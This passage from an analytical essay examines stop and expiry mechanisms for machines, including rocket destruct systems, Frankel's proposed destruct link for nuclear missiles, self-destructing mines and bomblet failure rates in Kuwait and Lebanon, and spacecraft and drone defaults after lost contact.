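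People can also decline to use a working stop. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course at lift-off and crashed near a village. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer quoted by O'Callaghan, says the rocket carried a destruct system but China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds.

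### Fixed rules on board

Many launch companies now leave the decision to a computer on the rocket. It works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation, applies the limit lines and other rules that analysts loaded before launch, and fires the charges without a human signal if the rocket breaks one. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* reports that such a system first served as the main destruct mechanism on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 19 February 2017. It had already flown on several launches as a backup, in a "shadow" mode.

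Speed was part of the reason. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard system takes milliseconds. A rocket moving at three kilometres a second covers 9 to 15 kilometres while the person decides. The FAA guide says that the human delay is usually the longest and very uncertain, partly because officers react more slowly when a flight has looked normal until then. Some officers are trained to act before a rocket reaches the line, which removes the delay but risks stopping a rocket that would have recovered.

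The command link was also hard to maintain. Raub's *New flight termination system improves launch tempo* lists problems with line of sight, radio coverage and signal transmission. Air Force Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* describes a room full of staff at Cape Canaveral, one of whom would turn a key to destroy the rocket, and outdoor equipment damaged by salt corrosion and by animals chewing the wires. A launch with a human-commanded stop used about 16 of the range's systems, while a launch with an onboard stop used about five.

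An onboard stop is part of the frozen specification, so its designers have to settle every question before lift-off. This works because the computer only has to determine where the rocket is, where it would fall and whether a few measurements are in range, and engineers can write explicit rules for all three. The FAA guide describes numerical rules as far more reliable than an officer's judgement that a flight looks erratic. But it also advises that, where a person is in charge, the rules should let that person stop an erratic rocket based on any other evidence. An onboard system has no such discretion, and a false navigation signal could mislead it in a way that a person watching a radar screen might notice.

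American rules require a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) adds that, on flights with astronauts, the agency must supplement the launch range's requirements and certify each flight separately. The software was originally meant to protect people on the ground, but ending a flight to protect them could kill the crew.

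### A stop that took 40 seconds

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched Starship and its booster from Boca Chica, Texas. The rocket left its expected path, and its onboard system issued a destruct command. In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA (2023) recorded an "unexpected delay" before the vehicle broke up. O'Callaghan puts the delay at about 40 seconds, during which the rocket tumbled in one piece.

SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the charges took far too long to rupture the tanks and the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord. He thought denser air at lower altitude had probably helped break up the rocket. In the earlier inequality N + D + S < H, N and D, the times to detect the trouble and decide to act, were close to zero, but S, the time for the order to take effect, was 40 seconds. The FAA guide puts typical hardware delays at under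 one second.

The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico. The rocket took 40 seconds to break up after the detonators fired, which could have been far too long if it had gone astray just after lift-off, with thousands of spectators nearby. SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the onboard stop system, and by mid-September the company was installing a new system on the next Starship. Makers need to test whether a stop command stops the agent. Checking only that the computer gave the order and the detonators fired would not have revealed this fault, because both worked.

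### Frankel's proposal for armed missiles

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Its second article, which Frankel quotes, requires a country whose weapon is involved in an accident to "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. Neither country has to succeed, and a government could argue that the duty covers only the means it already has. But Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, described it in 1980 as an international obligation to make every feasible effort to prevent a nuclear war by accident. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to stop a missile after launch.

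In 1990 he proposed a system that would detect an unauthorised launch, alert a control centre, let someone decide whether to destroy the missile, send the destruct signal and keep the other country informed throughout. Infrared sensors on early-warning satellites, backed by radar or sensors at the silos, could detect ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for this, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch. The transmitter could delay the signal to avoid revealing where the missile came from.

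The people with authority to launch a missile would also have authority to destroy it, since only they can say which launches are unauthorised. If the president delegated launch authority to a lower level of command, destruct authority would go with it. At levels without launch authority, different people would handle launching and destroying. The system could therefore stop a missile that a crew fired without orders, or let a president reverse a mistake, but it could not stop a president who was determined to launch.

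The destruct signal would be a random number of 32 binary digits, identical to one stored in the missile. Satellites about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre would relay it. Frankel allowed for 50 different codes, each sent six times, with long pauses, over ten minutes. That requires about 160 digits a second while the transmitter is active. The power needed is

P = 100 × kTb × 4πR²/(GA),

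where kTb is the radio noise in the missile's receiver, R the distance, G the factor by which the satellite's dish concentrates the signal, and A the effective area of the missile's antenna. The 100 makes the signal ten times stronger than the noise and leaves another factor of ten for losses. With a receiver at 300 kelvin, b = 160 hertz, G = 158 and A of about 8 square centimetres, the answer is 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses. The transmitter would cost little compared with launching the satellites and fitting a receiver to every warhead's re-entry vehicle.

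Frankel thought that a signal to disarm the warhead would be the cheapest and simplest method. But the country in the missile's path would still see a warhead approaching, and might fire back without proof that it had been disarmed. A conventional explosion big enough to show on radar might provide that proof, but the sender could fake one and leave the warhead intact. Frankel therefore also considered setting off the warhead in space at a very low yield, near the top of its arc, where other countries' satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could disarm itself, turn towards the ocean or the North Pole, climb to where radar could see it, and broadcast its change of course.

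### Could an enemy send the command?

The objection predates the proposal, and Allen and Levin trace it through Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* to General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command. Power argued that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let someone who knew how it worked turn the weapon into a dud. Schlosser wrote that the command refused to fit operational missiles with the destruct mechanism used on test missiles because the Soviets might learn to detonate them all in flight.

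Frankel showed that an enemy would be very unlikely to guess the code. A computer could quickly broadcast all of the about 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-digit binary number, but the missile would accept only a limited number of tries. If there are N possible codes and the missile accepts n tries, the chance of a correct guess is n/N. With 100 tries, that is about one in 43 million. Across 400 missiles with different codes, the chance of stopping even one would be about one in 107,000, and the chance of stopping them all would be negligible.

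He also had a good way to protect the codes from interception. Staff would change the codes periodically, and each new code would have to travel between the missile and the control centre. Before sending it, the equipment would combine it with a random key that both ends already held, writing 1 where the digits matched and 0 where they differed. With a key of 110110, the code 011010 would be sent as 010011. The receiver could recover the code by applying the same rule to 010011 and the key, but an eavesdropper without the key would learn nothing about the code. This works only if each key is truly random, secret and used once, so every change of code would need a new key.

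The third danger, espionage, was harder to address. Frankel admitted that nobody could reduce it to zero, and quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy's remark that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". He suggested storing codes for different missiles in different places, so that one spy could not collect them all. He also suggested splitting each code among several centres and requiring only some of the pieces to use it.

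Suppose each centre has a 10% chance of being unable to transmit when needed and a 1% chance of leaking its piece to an enemy, and that these events are independent.

| Centres needed to send the code | Stop fails when needed | Enemy can send it |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27% | 0.0001% |

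Requiring any two of three centres to agree makes the stop both more dependable and harder to steal than relying on one centre, so makers don't always have to give up one kind of safety to gain the other. But the improvement depends on the centres being independent of each other. A fault in equipment that all three use, or a spy among its designers, could defeat every arrangement in the table.

Frankel's last safeguard was a second code that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct mechanism. Leaders could send it once they had irrevocably decided on an attack, making stolen destruct codes useless. He proposed keeping this code high in the chain of command, so that leaders could still destroy a missile fired by mistake lower down.

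This answers the objection for a deliberate attack, if the message reaches the missiles. It works less well for launch on warning, in which a country fires before the enemy's missiles arrive. Frankel would leave the destruct mechanism active in that case, so that leaders could use the missiles' flight time, about 20 minutes, to check whether the warning was real. If it was, an enemy with stolen codes could use them during the same 20 minutes. Leaders might also launch more readily if they believed they could still call off the attack. Frankel acknowledged that a president could use the system to "play chicken", though he found this unrealistic given how leaders had behaved until then.

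Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea of a destruct system mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links even more and, if forced to choose, somewhat preferred the destruct system. A permissive action link could prevent a commander from firing, whereas a destruct command would act only after the weapon had been launched.

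### What has changed since 1990

Armed missiles still had no destruct link in 2024. Allen and Levin argue that officials have grossly underestimated how well engineers can now protect such a link, and they want one on Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III. Navigation satellites already send data at about 50 digits a second, fast enough to send a 32-digit code in less than a second. Crews could load new codes immediately before launch, leaving a spy little time to steal them. Chip makers have also added many protections against tampering.

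Their case for the radio link is convincing, but the link was already the strongest part of Frankel's proposal. They say less about how the other country would know that the stop had worked. One of their options is to disarm the warhead before or during its descent, which would leave an object on course that the target country could not recognise as harmless. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, though no code can compensate for a chip that an enemy has altered.

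The false alarm of 1983 shows why a remote link could be useful. A Soviet satellite network mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket flares and reported an American attack, but the officer Stanislav Petrov judged the report to be false. Allen and Levin argue that if the Soviet Union had launched in response, its commanders would have realised their mistake within minutes. The missiles would still have been in the air, but the commanders would have had no way to stop them.

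Blair and colleagues describe an American situation in which a destruct link might help. Ten people control a squadron of 50 missiles, but any two of them can launch a strike once the president has sent the universal code. The link would give the president a chance to stop the strike if two officers misread the situation and launched. But the president sends that code because communications may fail, and Frankel expected most accidental launches to happen while communications were intact.

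The test ranges' solution, an onboard computer that detects when a rocket has left its planned path, would not work here. A missile that a crew launches without permission flies exactly as its designers intended, so its position and speed don't reveal the problem, and only somebody outside the missile knows that the crew lacked permission.

### Weighing the two failures

Let p be the chance that the makers will need to stop an agent, r the chance that the stop then works, and L the harm it would prevent. Let q be the chance that the stop takes effect wrongly, by accident or at an enemy's command, and M the harm that this would do. The stop is worth having if

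prL > qM.

This decision is easy for a test rocket. Suppose one rocket in 50 strays and false alarms end one good flight in 1,000. If r is close to 1, the stop is worth having unless losing a good rocket is more than 20 times as bad as letting a stray one fly on, perhaps into a town.

For an armed missile, L is the harm from one unauthorised launch, and M is the harm from losing much of a country's nuclear force in the middle of a war. Nobody can measure p or q. But Frankel suspected that an unauthorised launch during the Cold War may have been about as likely as an authorised one, and an enemy would gain from the destruct codes only after an authorised launch. If both kinds of launch have probability p, and c is the chance that the enemy has the codes, then q = pc, and the condition becomes

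rL > cM.

The result does not depend on the unknown p. With c at 1% and r near 1, the link is worth having unless losing the force is more than about 100 times as bad as one unauthorised launch. The Strategic Air Command could have replied that the two chances are connected, because an enemy that held the codes, or wrongly believed it did, might attack for that reason, which would make war more likely. This possibility seems to me the best reason to hesitate over Frankel's proposal, and his calculations about guessing and radio power do not rule it out.

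Giving each missile its own code reduces M, because a thief who steals one code can stop only one missile. This suits missiles well, since the authorities would normally want to stop only one or a few. It suits software less well, because copies of a faulty AI agent share the same fault and its makers may need to stop all of them at once. They would have to keep every code ready for use, which would make the collection a target for thieves.

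Whether to include a remote stop also depends on who owns the agent. A rocket's owner accepts a stop that the launch range controls as a condition of launching, and spectators nearby benefit from it. A foreign buyer of AI chips with a built-in kill switch would bear the risk of a wrongful stop while someone else controlled it, which helps explain why Nvidia opposes such switches.

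## Timers and self-destruction

Unlike a remote stop, a timer inside the agent needs no signal that an enemy could block or forge. But the makers have to choose the stop time in advance, so the agent may stop while they still need it or keep running after they no longer do.

Governments wrote such limits into law more than a century ago. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the State Department's text, forbids navies to lay drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The hour starts only when control ends, so a crew that stays with its drifting mines can keep them live for longer.

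*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The treaty also covers only mines that explode on contact, which excludes most modern ones. Even so, the study credits it with shaping customary law on sea mines. The treaty is therefore good evidence of what governments thought reasonable, but it provides little evidence of whether the mechanisms worked.

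### Inside a scatterable mine

Land mines without timers can stay active for years. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. The United States has built scatterable mines that destroy themselves after a set time. Aircraft, artillery or vehicles spread them over the surface. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, quotes an Army field manual on how they work.

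A mine needs two signals at launch before it can arm. One is usually physical, such as the spin of an artillery shell, and the other is electronic and also starts the timer. A short countdown then lets the mine come to rest and gives the aircraft or truck time to leave. When the countdown ends, the mine tests its circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up immediately.

The remaining mines stay active until something sets them off or the timer runs out. Most systems offer settings of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and mines destroy themselves at between 80% and 100% of the chosen time, so those on the 4-hour setting start exploding after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If the timer fails, the battery should still run down within 90 to 120 days, after which the mine can no longer work as intended.

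The timer is an active limit, because it takes effect only if a clock, a circuit and a detonator all work. The battery is a passive limit, which takes effect when something runs out. The land mine treaty *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) makes the same distinction. It defines self-deactivation as making a munition inoperable through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component", and gives a battery as its example.

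### The 1996 limits

The protocol sets two limits for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Together these limit how often the backup may fail:

P(timer fails) × P(backup fails, given that the timer failed) ≤ 0.001.

The backup may fail in at most 1% of the remaining mines if 10% of timers fail, or in at most 5% if only 2% of timers fail.

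If the two mechanisms fail independently, makers can measure the backup's failure rate by testing the backup alone. A defect that disables both would make that test misleading. If one mine in 200 had such a defect, each mechanism could still meet its own target, but five times as many mines as the protocol allows would still work after 120 days.

The limits count only activated mines, so they exclude any mine that never armed. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the 1996 protocol sets no percentages and requires a timer and a backup only "to the extent feasible". Armies may still lay anti-personnel mines by hand without a timer or backup if they mark, fence and guard the area and clear it before they leave, so in effect the protocol requires expiry where people stop keeping watch.

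Some mines carry an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when somebody tries to move it. The protocol also bans any such device that could keep working after the mine itself has stopped, since a mine with a dead battery might otherwise still kill the person who picked it up.

### What one contractor found in Kuwait

The Pentagon told GAO that testers had tried nearly 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years and found none still live afterwards. The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99% and that of the battery backup above 99.999%. By the rule of three, 67,000 tests with no live mines left give 95% confidence that the rate of live mines is below about one in 22,000 under test conditions. But the Army's field manual warned soldiers that 2% to 5% of these mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

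According to Good Morning America, the Pentagon later made the stronger claim that such a mine has only a six-in-a-million chance of being active after its set time. Testers would need about 500,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate that directly.

American forces reported using about 118,000 scatterable mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly all were Gator mines, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs. The rest were anti-personnel ADAM and anti-tank RAAM mines, which artillery fires. After the war, Kuwait hired contractors to clear the battlefield, and an American company, CMS, took one of seven sectors. CMS reported finding 1,977 American mine duds in that sector, whereas a failure rate of 0.01% should have left about 12 from the entire war.

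| Mine | Reported used in the war | Duds reported in one sector | Duds as a share of mines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM | 432 | 746 | 173% |

The last row cannot be right, because 432 mines cannot leave 746 duds. The Department of Defense (2002) used this error to argue that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. It also complained that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance, and said that no evidence showed American mines had caused any American casualties.

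GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no better data. The Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance work in 1992 and thought CMS's methods and records were thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid CMS by the area cleared, not by the item, so the company had no obvious reason to inflate the count. The RAAM figures remain unexplained, though American forces may have used more mines than they recorded. The Army was unsure whether it had laid two minefields of its own.

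For the Gator mines alone, CMS reported 1,046 duds out of 116,770, or 0.9%. The true share may be higher, since aircraft also dropped Gators outside this sector. Poor records of how many mines were dropped cannot explain the gap between this figure and a failure rate of 0.01%. The United States had nearly 700,000 Gators in 1990, and even if it had dropped all of them, 1,046 duds would be 0.15%. Misidentification could explain the gap only if CMS had been wrong about roughly 99 of every 100 Gators it recorded.

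More likely, many of the duds had never armed. In Gator tests that GAO describes, 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground, but 3% of the surviving anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel ones failed to arm. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators dropped in 1991 would have landed intact and unarmed, nearly four times as many as CMS found. The Pentagon's 99.99% could still be correct if it describes only armed mines, but it would then leave out the unarmed ones that a farmer might find.

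This does not explain everything CMS's staff described. They told GAO that the mines had not self-destructed as designed and that staff had treated them as hazardous. Some had seen what they believed were Gator duds explode more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, and they suspected the desert heat.

Tests since the war also fit poorly with the Pentagon's claim. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM mines at over 7% with short timers and over 10% with long ones. In a test of mines for the Volcano, a dispenser that scatters them from trucks or helicopters, 66 out of 564 failed in some way. These included 24 that had not armed, six that exploded early, one that exploded late, and one dud that could still explode. If one mine in 10,000 were such a dud, a test of 564 mines would have about a 5% chance of producing any.

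Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*, reports that the Army is testing an autonomous version of the Volcano, a dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. At the rates in the earlier test, a full load would contain about 112 faulty mines, including one or two duds that could explode.

### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

Cluster weapons scatter bomblets that should explode when they land, and some bomblets carry a timer as a backup. The Israeli M85 was widely considered the best of these. Many governments that stocked it claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled with these bomblets in 2006. At the three sites with enough evidence for firm figures, the failure rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

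These figures leave out shells that failed to open properly. At one site this removed 43 duds from the count. Clearance teams knew only of places where duds remained, which biased the figures upward, but probably not by much. Each shell held 49 bomblets, so with a true failure rate of 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds and nobody would report them. The other shells would have an average failure rate of about 2.6%, still far below what the researchers found.

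The timer helped so little partly because damage to a bomblet before it armed disabled both the timer and the impact fuze. Some bomblets had been crushed as the shell pushed them out, some had parts broken by excessive spin, and others had been hit by fragments from a neighbouring bomblet. Other duds had armed fully and showed no damage. King and colleagues thought the best explanation for these was a faulty explosive component, which would have stopped both mechanisms. Two independent mechanisms that each failed one time in ten would both fail only once in a hundred, but a single fault could disable both of the M85's.

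Makers had tested the bomblet by firing it onto hard ground, which could hardly reveal this because the impact fuze usually works there and the timer is rarely needed. If the fuze works 99% of the time, a trial of 1,000 bomblets tests the timer about ten times. Even ten successes out of ten would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. A better test would disable the fuze and subject the bomblets to the rough handling of a real firing.

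Other test conditions were also more favorable than those in the field. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) describes acceptance tests of American artillery bomblets, which had no timers. The Army fired them at about room temperature, and roughly 3% failed. GAO warned that rates in combat might differ, and the Army later estimated that about 8% of its bomblets of all kinds had failed in the Gulf War. Terrain causes similar problems for scatterable mines. Between 5% and 15% of them come to rest on their edges, and in 1991 Marines found that shifting sand had buried mines that landed on the surface.

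Conditions in Lebanon were favorable for the bomblets because the ground was mostly firm, the weather was good, the bomblets were fairly new, and the gun crews were under little fire. King and colleagues expected worse results from old stock on soft or overgrown ground.

The M85 still did much better than the older American bomblets used in the same war, which had no timers. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the timer rather than from newer stock and better manufacturing. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*, which accompanies a new edition of the study, accepts that self-destruct features can lower failure rates to a limited extent, but adds that complicated mechanisms can make the remaining duds less predictable and so more dangerous to clear.

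### Whether a dud is still live

Some manufacturers and governments counted only "hazardous" duds, meaning those that had armed, and so gave the M85 a failure rate of 0.06%. But an unarmed dud still contains its explosive, and movement can complete an interrupted arming sequence. Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds in concrete mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. According to Norwegian People's Aid, 19.4% of the M85s and 35% of a German type exploded.

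The same problem arises with mines. GAO mentions an anti-tank mine that did not explode when testers triggered it, but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. A mine like this may fail to explode under a passing truck but still kill a child who picks it up. The 1996 limits are based on whether a mine still works as a mine, so they can miss this danger.

People who clear mines have to treat every dud as live. For Gator mines, American bomb disposal teams wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest timer setting, and then usually blow up the duds where they lie. They wait partly because the mines self-destruct by exploding, so a timer that runs late could kill someone working nearby.

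### What the battery adds

A dying battery is a much cruder limit than a timer. It takes months, and it leaves the explosive in the ground. But it also limits how long a timer failure can matter. Suppose crews set mines to 4 hours, a share f of the timers fail, and every mine whose timer fails stays live until its battery dies after 120 days, or 2,880 hours. If nothing sets the mines off, they stay live for an average of about

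4(1 − f) + 2,880f hours.

The last column of this table replaces the 120 days with ten years, to represent a mine that has no backup.

| Timers that fail | Average live time with the battery limit | Average live time without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.3 hours | 13 hours |
| 1% | 33 hours | 37 days |
| 5% | 6 days | 6 months |

If timers work as well as the Pentagon claimed, adding a battery limit hardly changes the average time a mine stays live. If 5% of timers fail, the battery limit cuts that average from six months to six days. At that failure rate, mines with only a battery limit, which always stay live for 120 days, would have a shorter average than mines with only a 4-hour timer.

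Passive limits also tend to fail more safely. A hard landing that breaks the clock can leave a mine live, whereas one that breaks the battery makes the mine stop sooner. Makers can measure on a workbench how long a battery lasts under load, without imagining everything that might happen to the mine. They still need to check for conditions that make the battery last longer, such as cold that slows its discharge or a broken circuit that stops drawing current.

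The two kinds of limit therefore need separate figures. A claim that mines are safe after 120 days could rest almost entirely on the battery, and someone who needs to cross the field on the second day would learn nothing from it about the timer. The evidence for the battery is also weaker than the claim of 99.999% suggests. The counts from Kuwait do not show which duds had lost power, and the explosions that CMS's staff described happened long after every battery should have been flat. If heat caused those explosions, the batteries may have run down as designed without making the mines safe.

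### American policy since 2025

The United States now relies more heavily on these mechanisms. In a memorandum of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025) replaced a policy that had banned anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula (Daily Herald, *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*). The interim rules set no express geographic limits and let regional commanders approve the use of mines, but they allow only mines with both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation feature.

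The interim rules set stricter time limits than the 1996 protocol. The department requires makers to design every mine, including anti-vehicle and hand-laid ones, to self-destruct within 30 days. It also wants regular checks on whether both features still work in stored mines. The memorandum ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. The interim rules were to apply until the secretary signed one.

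In March 2026, images from Iran appeared to show Gator anti-tank mines near villages. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to say whether it had used the mines. Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), a letter to the secretary, asked what precautions the military takes against mines that malfunction, whether it had warned civilians, and what its current policy was.

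Warnings matter even if every timer works, because people can wait for a minefield to expire only if they know where it is and when its timers end. In 1991 even American troops often lacked this information. An Army report that GAO quotes found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that ground units had unknowingly driven into the minefields.

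## What a machine does after contact is lost

A land mine can end its task by exploding or running out of battery, but a space probe or a driverless taxi carrying a passenger needs a better way to respond when nobody can reach it. Before release, its makers have to choose a default action for when no order arrives or its instructions do not cover the situation. They usually choose some form of stopping. This suits a probe coasting between planets, but driverless cars that stopped to wait for help have delayed an ambulance and fire crews.

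### Fault protection on a spacecraft

If a gas valve on the Cassini probe had stuck open near Saturn, the pressure in its tanks could have become catastrophic before the first warning reached Earth, well over an hour later. In the earlier inequality N + D + S < H, N alone could have exceeded H. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, uses this example to explain why NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds automatic responses into its probes. JPL generally automates a response only where a response from the ground would be too late or impractical. People on the ground diagnose every fault and decide when to resume normal work.

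The automatic part consists of monitors and responses. A monitor is a small program that compares a measurement, such as a temperature or a voltage, with a set threshold. Many monitors have a persistence filter, which counts consecutive bad readings and triggers the response only when the count reaches a chosen number. If a sensor gives a false reading 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that three consecutive readings are all false is one in a million. The filter adds some delay, and it doesn't help with a sensor that is stuck on a false value, so engineers may also program a monitor to detect failed sensors and ignore them.

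JPL's designers rank the goals of the responses. Protecting the functions the craft cannot do without comes first, followed by protecting its performance and its supplies, such as fuel. Avoiding disruption to planned work and making recovery easier for the ground team come after those.

The general-purpose response is safe mode, in which the craft stops its main task and waits for new commands. It cancels the command sequence it was running, switches off everything inessential, and turns to an angle at which no part will overheat or freeze. It switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries less data than the main dish but does not need accurate pointing. Cassini turned its main dish towards the Sun, which is easy to find and, seen from Saturn, is never more than about six degrees from Earth.

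Safe mode runs on the main computer, so it cannot work if the computer has no power. Cassini therefore also had a lower-level response in its power system. If one of its three nuclear generators shorted out, the power system would isolate all three, cut off inessential equipment, restore the voltage and switch the essential devices back on. The computer could then reconnect the two good generators and enter safe mode.

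JPL's designers assume that only one fault occurs at a time, because responses to several at once would be hard to predict. They also do not usually require protection against design errors, sabotage or operator mistakes.

### The command-loss timer

A probe that receives no commands cannot tell whether its receiver has broken or no one has sent any. JPL handles this with a countdown timer, usually set to several days, that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the spacecraft proceeds as though its own equipment were at fault.

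Morgan describes Cassini's response to lost contact. The probe first entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it began switching to its spare radio units and changing antennas, pausing for five to seven hours after each group of changes. Finally, it switched to its second main computer and started again. As soon as a command got through, the probe stopped switching and kept the configuration that had worked.

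A space probe's command-loss timer expires unless someone renews it, as a lease does, but its expiry makes the probe try to regain contact with Earth rather than stop. Controllers therefore have to send a command every few days, even when they want nothing done, or the probe will abandon its work unnecessarily. JPL's other fault responses switch off after their last step so that a false alarm cannot make them repeat forever. The command-loss response keeps repeating because the probe might otherwise never regain contact.

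The pauses have to suit the distance. If controllers want to see the effect of a change before they reply, each pause must be longer than

2d/c + r,

where d is the distance to Earth, c the speed of light and r the time people need to react. At Saturn the first term is more than two hours, which leaves less than five hours of the longest ordinary pause for the people. At Voyager 1's present distance it is two days, so trying six configurations in this way would take at least twelve days.

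### Voyager 2 in July 2023

On 21 July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a series of commands that accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, according to NASA JPL. At a distance of 19.9 billion kilometres, this put the centre of its radio beam about 700 million kilometres from Earth. The spacecraft's data stopped arriving, and it could no longer receive ordinary commands. JPL's fault protection usually does not have to cover operator mistakes like this one.

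Voyager 2 nevertheless had a default that covered this failure. Pasadena Now quotes a JPL statement that the probe resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and that the next reset was due on 15 October. The reset runs on a schedule, so it would have worked even if no onboard monitor had detected a fault. The possible wait of 86 days was tolerable because Voyager 2 needed no steering to stay on course, and the main loss would have been scientific data.

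The team regained contact before the October reset. It first picked up the probe's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield data but showed that Voyager 2 was still working. It then used a large antenna in Canberra to send a much stronger command, which NASA called a "shout", hoping that the probe's misaligned antenna would pick it up. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the team waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked, according to NASA's *Mission Update* (2023). Full contact returned on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake. JPL had warned that the shout might fail, in which case the team could still have relied on the October reset.

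### When stopping loses the mission

Safe mode can destroy a mission if it starts at the wrong moment. When Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, it had to fire its engine for about an hour and a half to enter orbit. If it had shut the engine down early and waited for orders, it could have flown past the planet. Controllers could not have rescued it, because the burn was nearly over by the time they could learn it had begun.

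Suppose a monitor reports a fault. Let s be the chance that carrying on will lose the mission, and b the chance that stopping will lose it. Stopping is the better choice only if

s > b.

During a quiet cruise, entering safe mode is very unlikely to lose the spacecraft, so even a doubtful alarm justifies it. During a burn into orbit, entering safe mode may be almost certain to lose the spacecraft, which should then carry on unless the fault is almost certain to be fatal anyway. An alarm with a 30% chance of being serious should therefore trigger safe mode during the cruise but not during such a burn.

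Morgan, drawing on Cassini's requirements, explains that under JPL's rules a spacecraft must complete a critical event on time, and that its safety has lower priority until then. If a fault response has to interrupt a critical sequence, the sequence resumes when the response ends, whereas an ordinary sequence stays cancelled until people restart it. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) likewise gives the main purpose of fault protection as reaching a safe state that can accept commands, "except during critical event periods". It lists Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini as users of its fault protection practice.

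Engineers can change a probe's default in this way because they know years ahead when it will reach a planet. A drone or a car may need a different default from one minute to the next, and engineers can't schedule those changes in advance.

### Drones that lose their link

Drones often lose contact with their operators, usually for a short time. Their makers can choose from three main defaults, and each depends on something about the surroundings.

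| Default | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Circle in place | The outage is short and the airspace is clear | Fuel runs low, or the interference continues |
| Return to base | The drone knows its position and has a safe route | Navigation fails, or an enemy follows it home |
| Land at once | Open ground lies below | People, traffic or enemy troops are below |

On 2 August 2010, controllers at the Patuxent River naval base in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, about 75 minutes into a test flight. It should have returned to base, FlightGlobal reported, but it flew northwest instead, travelling about 23 miles and entering restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city.

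According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), the helicopter apparently received a command just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine and dropped the routine, even though the link was too poor for anyone to fly it. The Navy blamed a software anomaly and restricted flights until it had a fix.

A failing link can come and go, so a single message is weak evidence that contact has returned. Engineers could require a drone to continue its lost-link routine until contact has been steady for some time (a persistence filter), or until an operator explicitly cancels it. Testers would also need to send commands at every stage of the routine, because a test that cuts the link cleanly and leaves it off would have missed this fault.

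Other precautions kept the incident small. The Fire Scout broadcast a code telling air traffic controllers that it had lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with the civil aviation authority. The operators then moved to a second control station, recovered the link and landed the helicopter. The Register mentions an earlier case in which a Reaper, an armed drone, failed to follow its lost-link procedure over Afghanistan. Nobody regained control of it, and an American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

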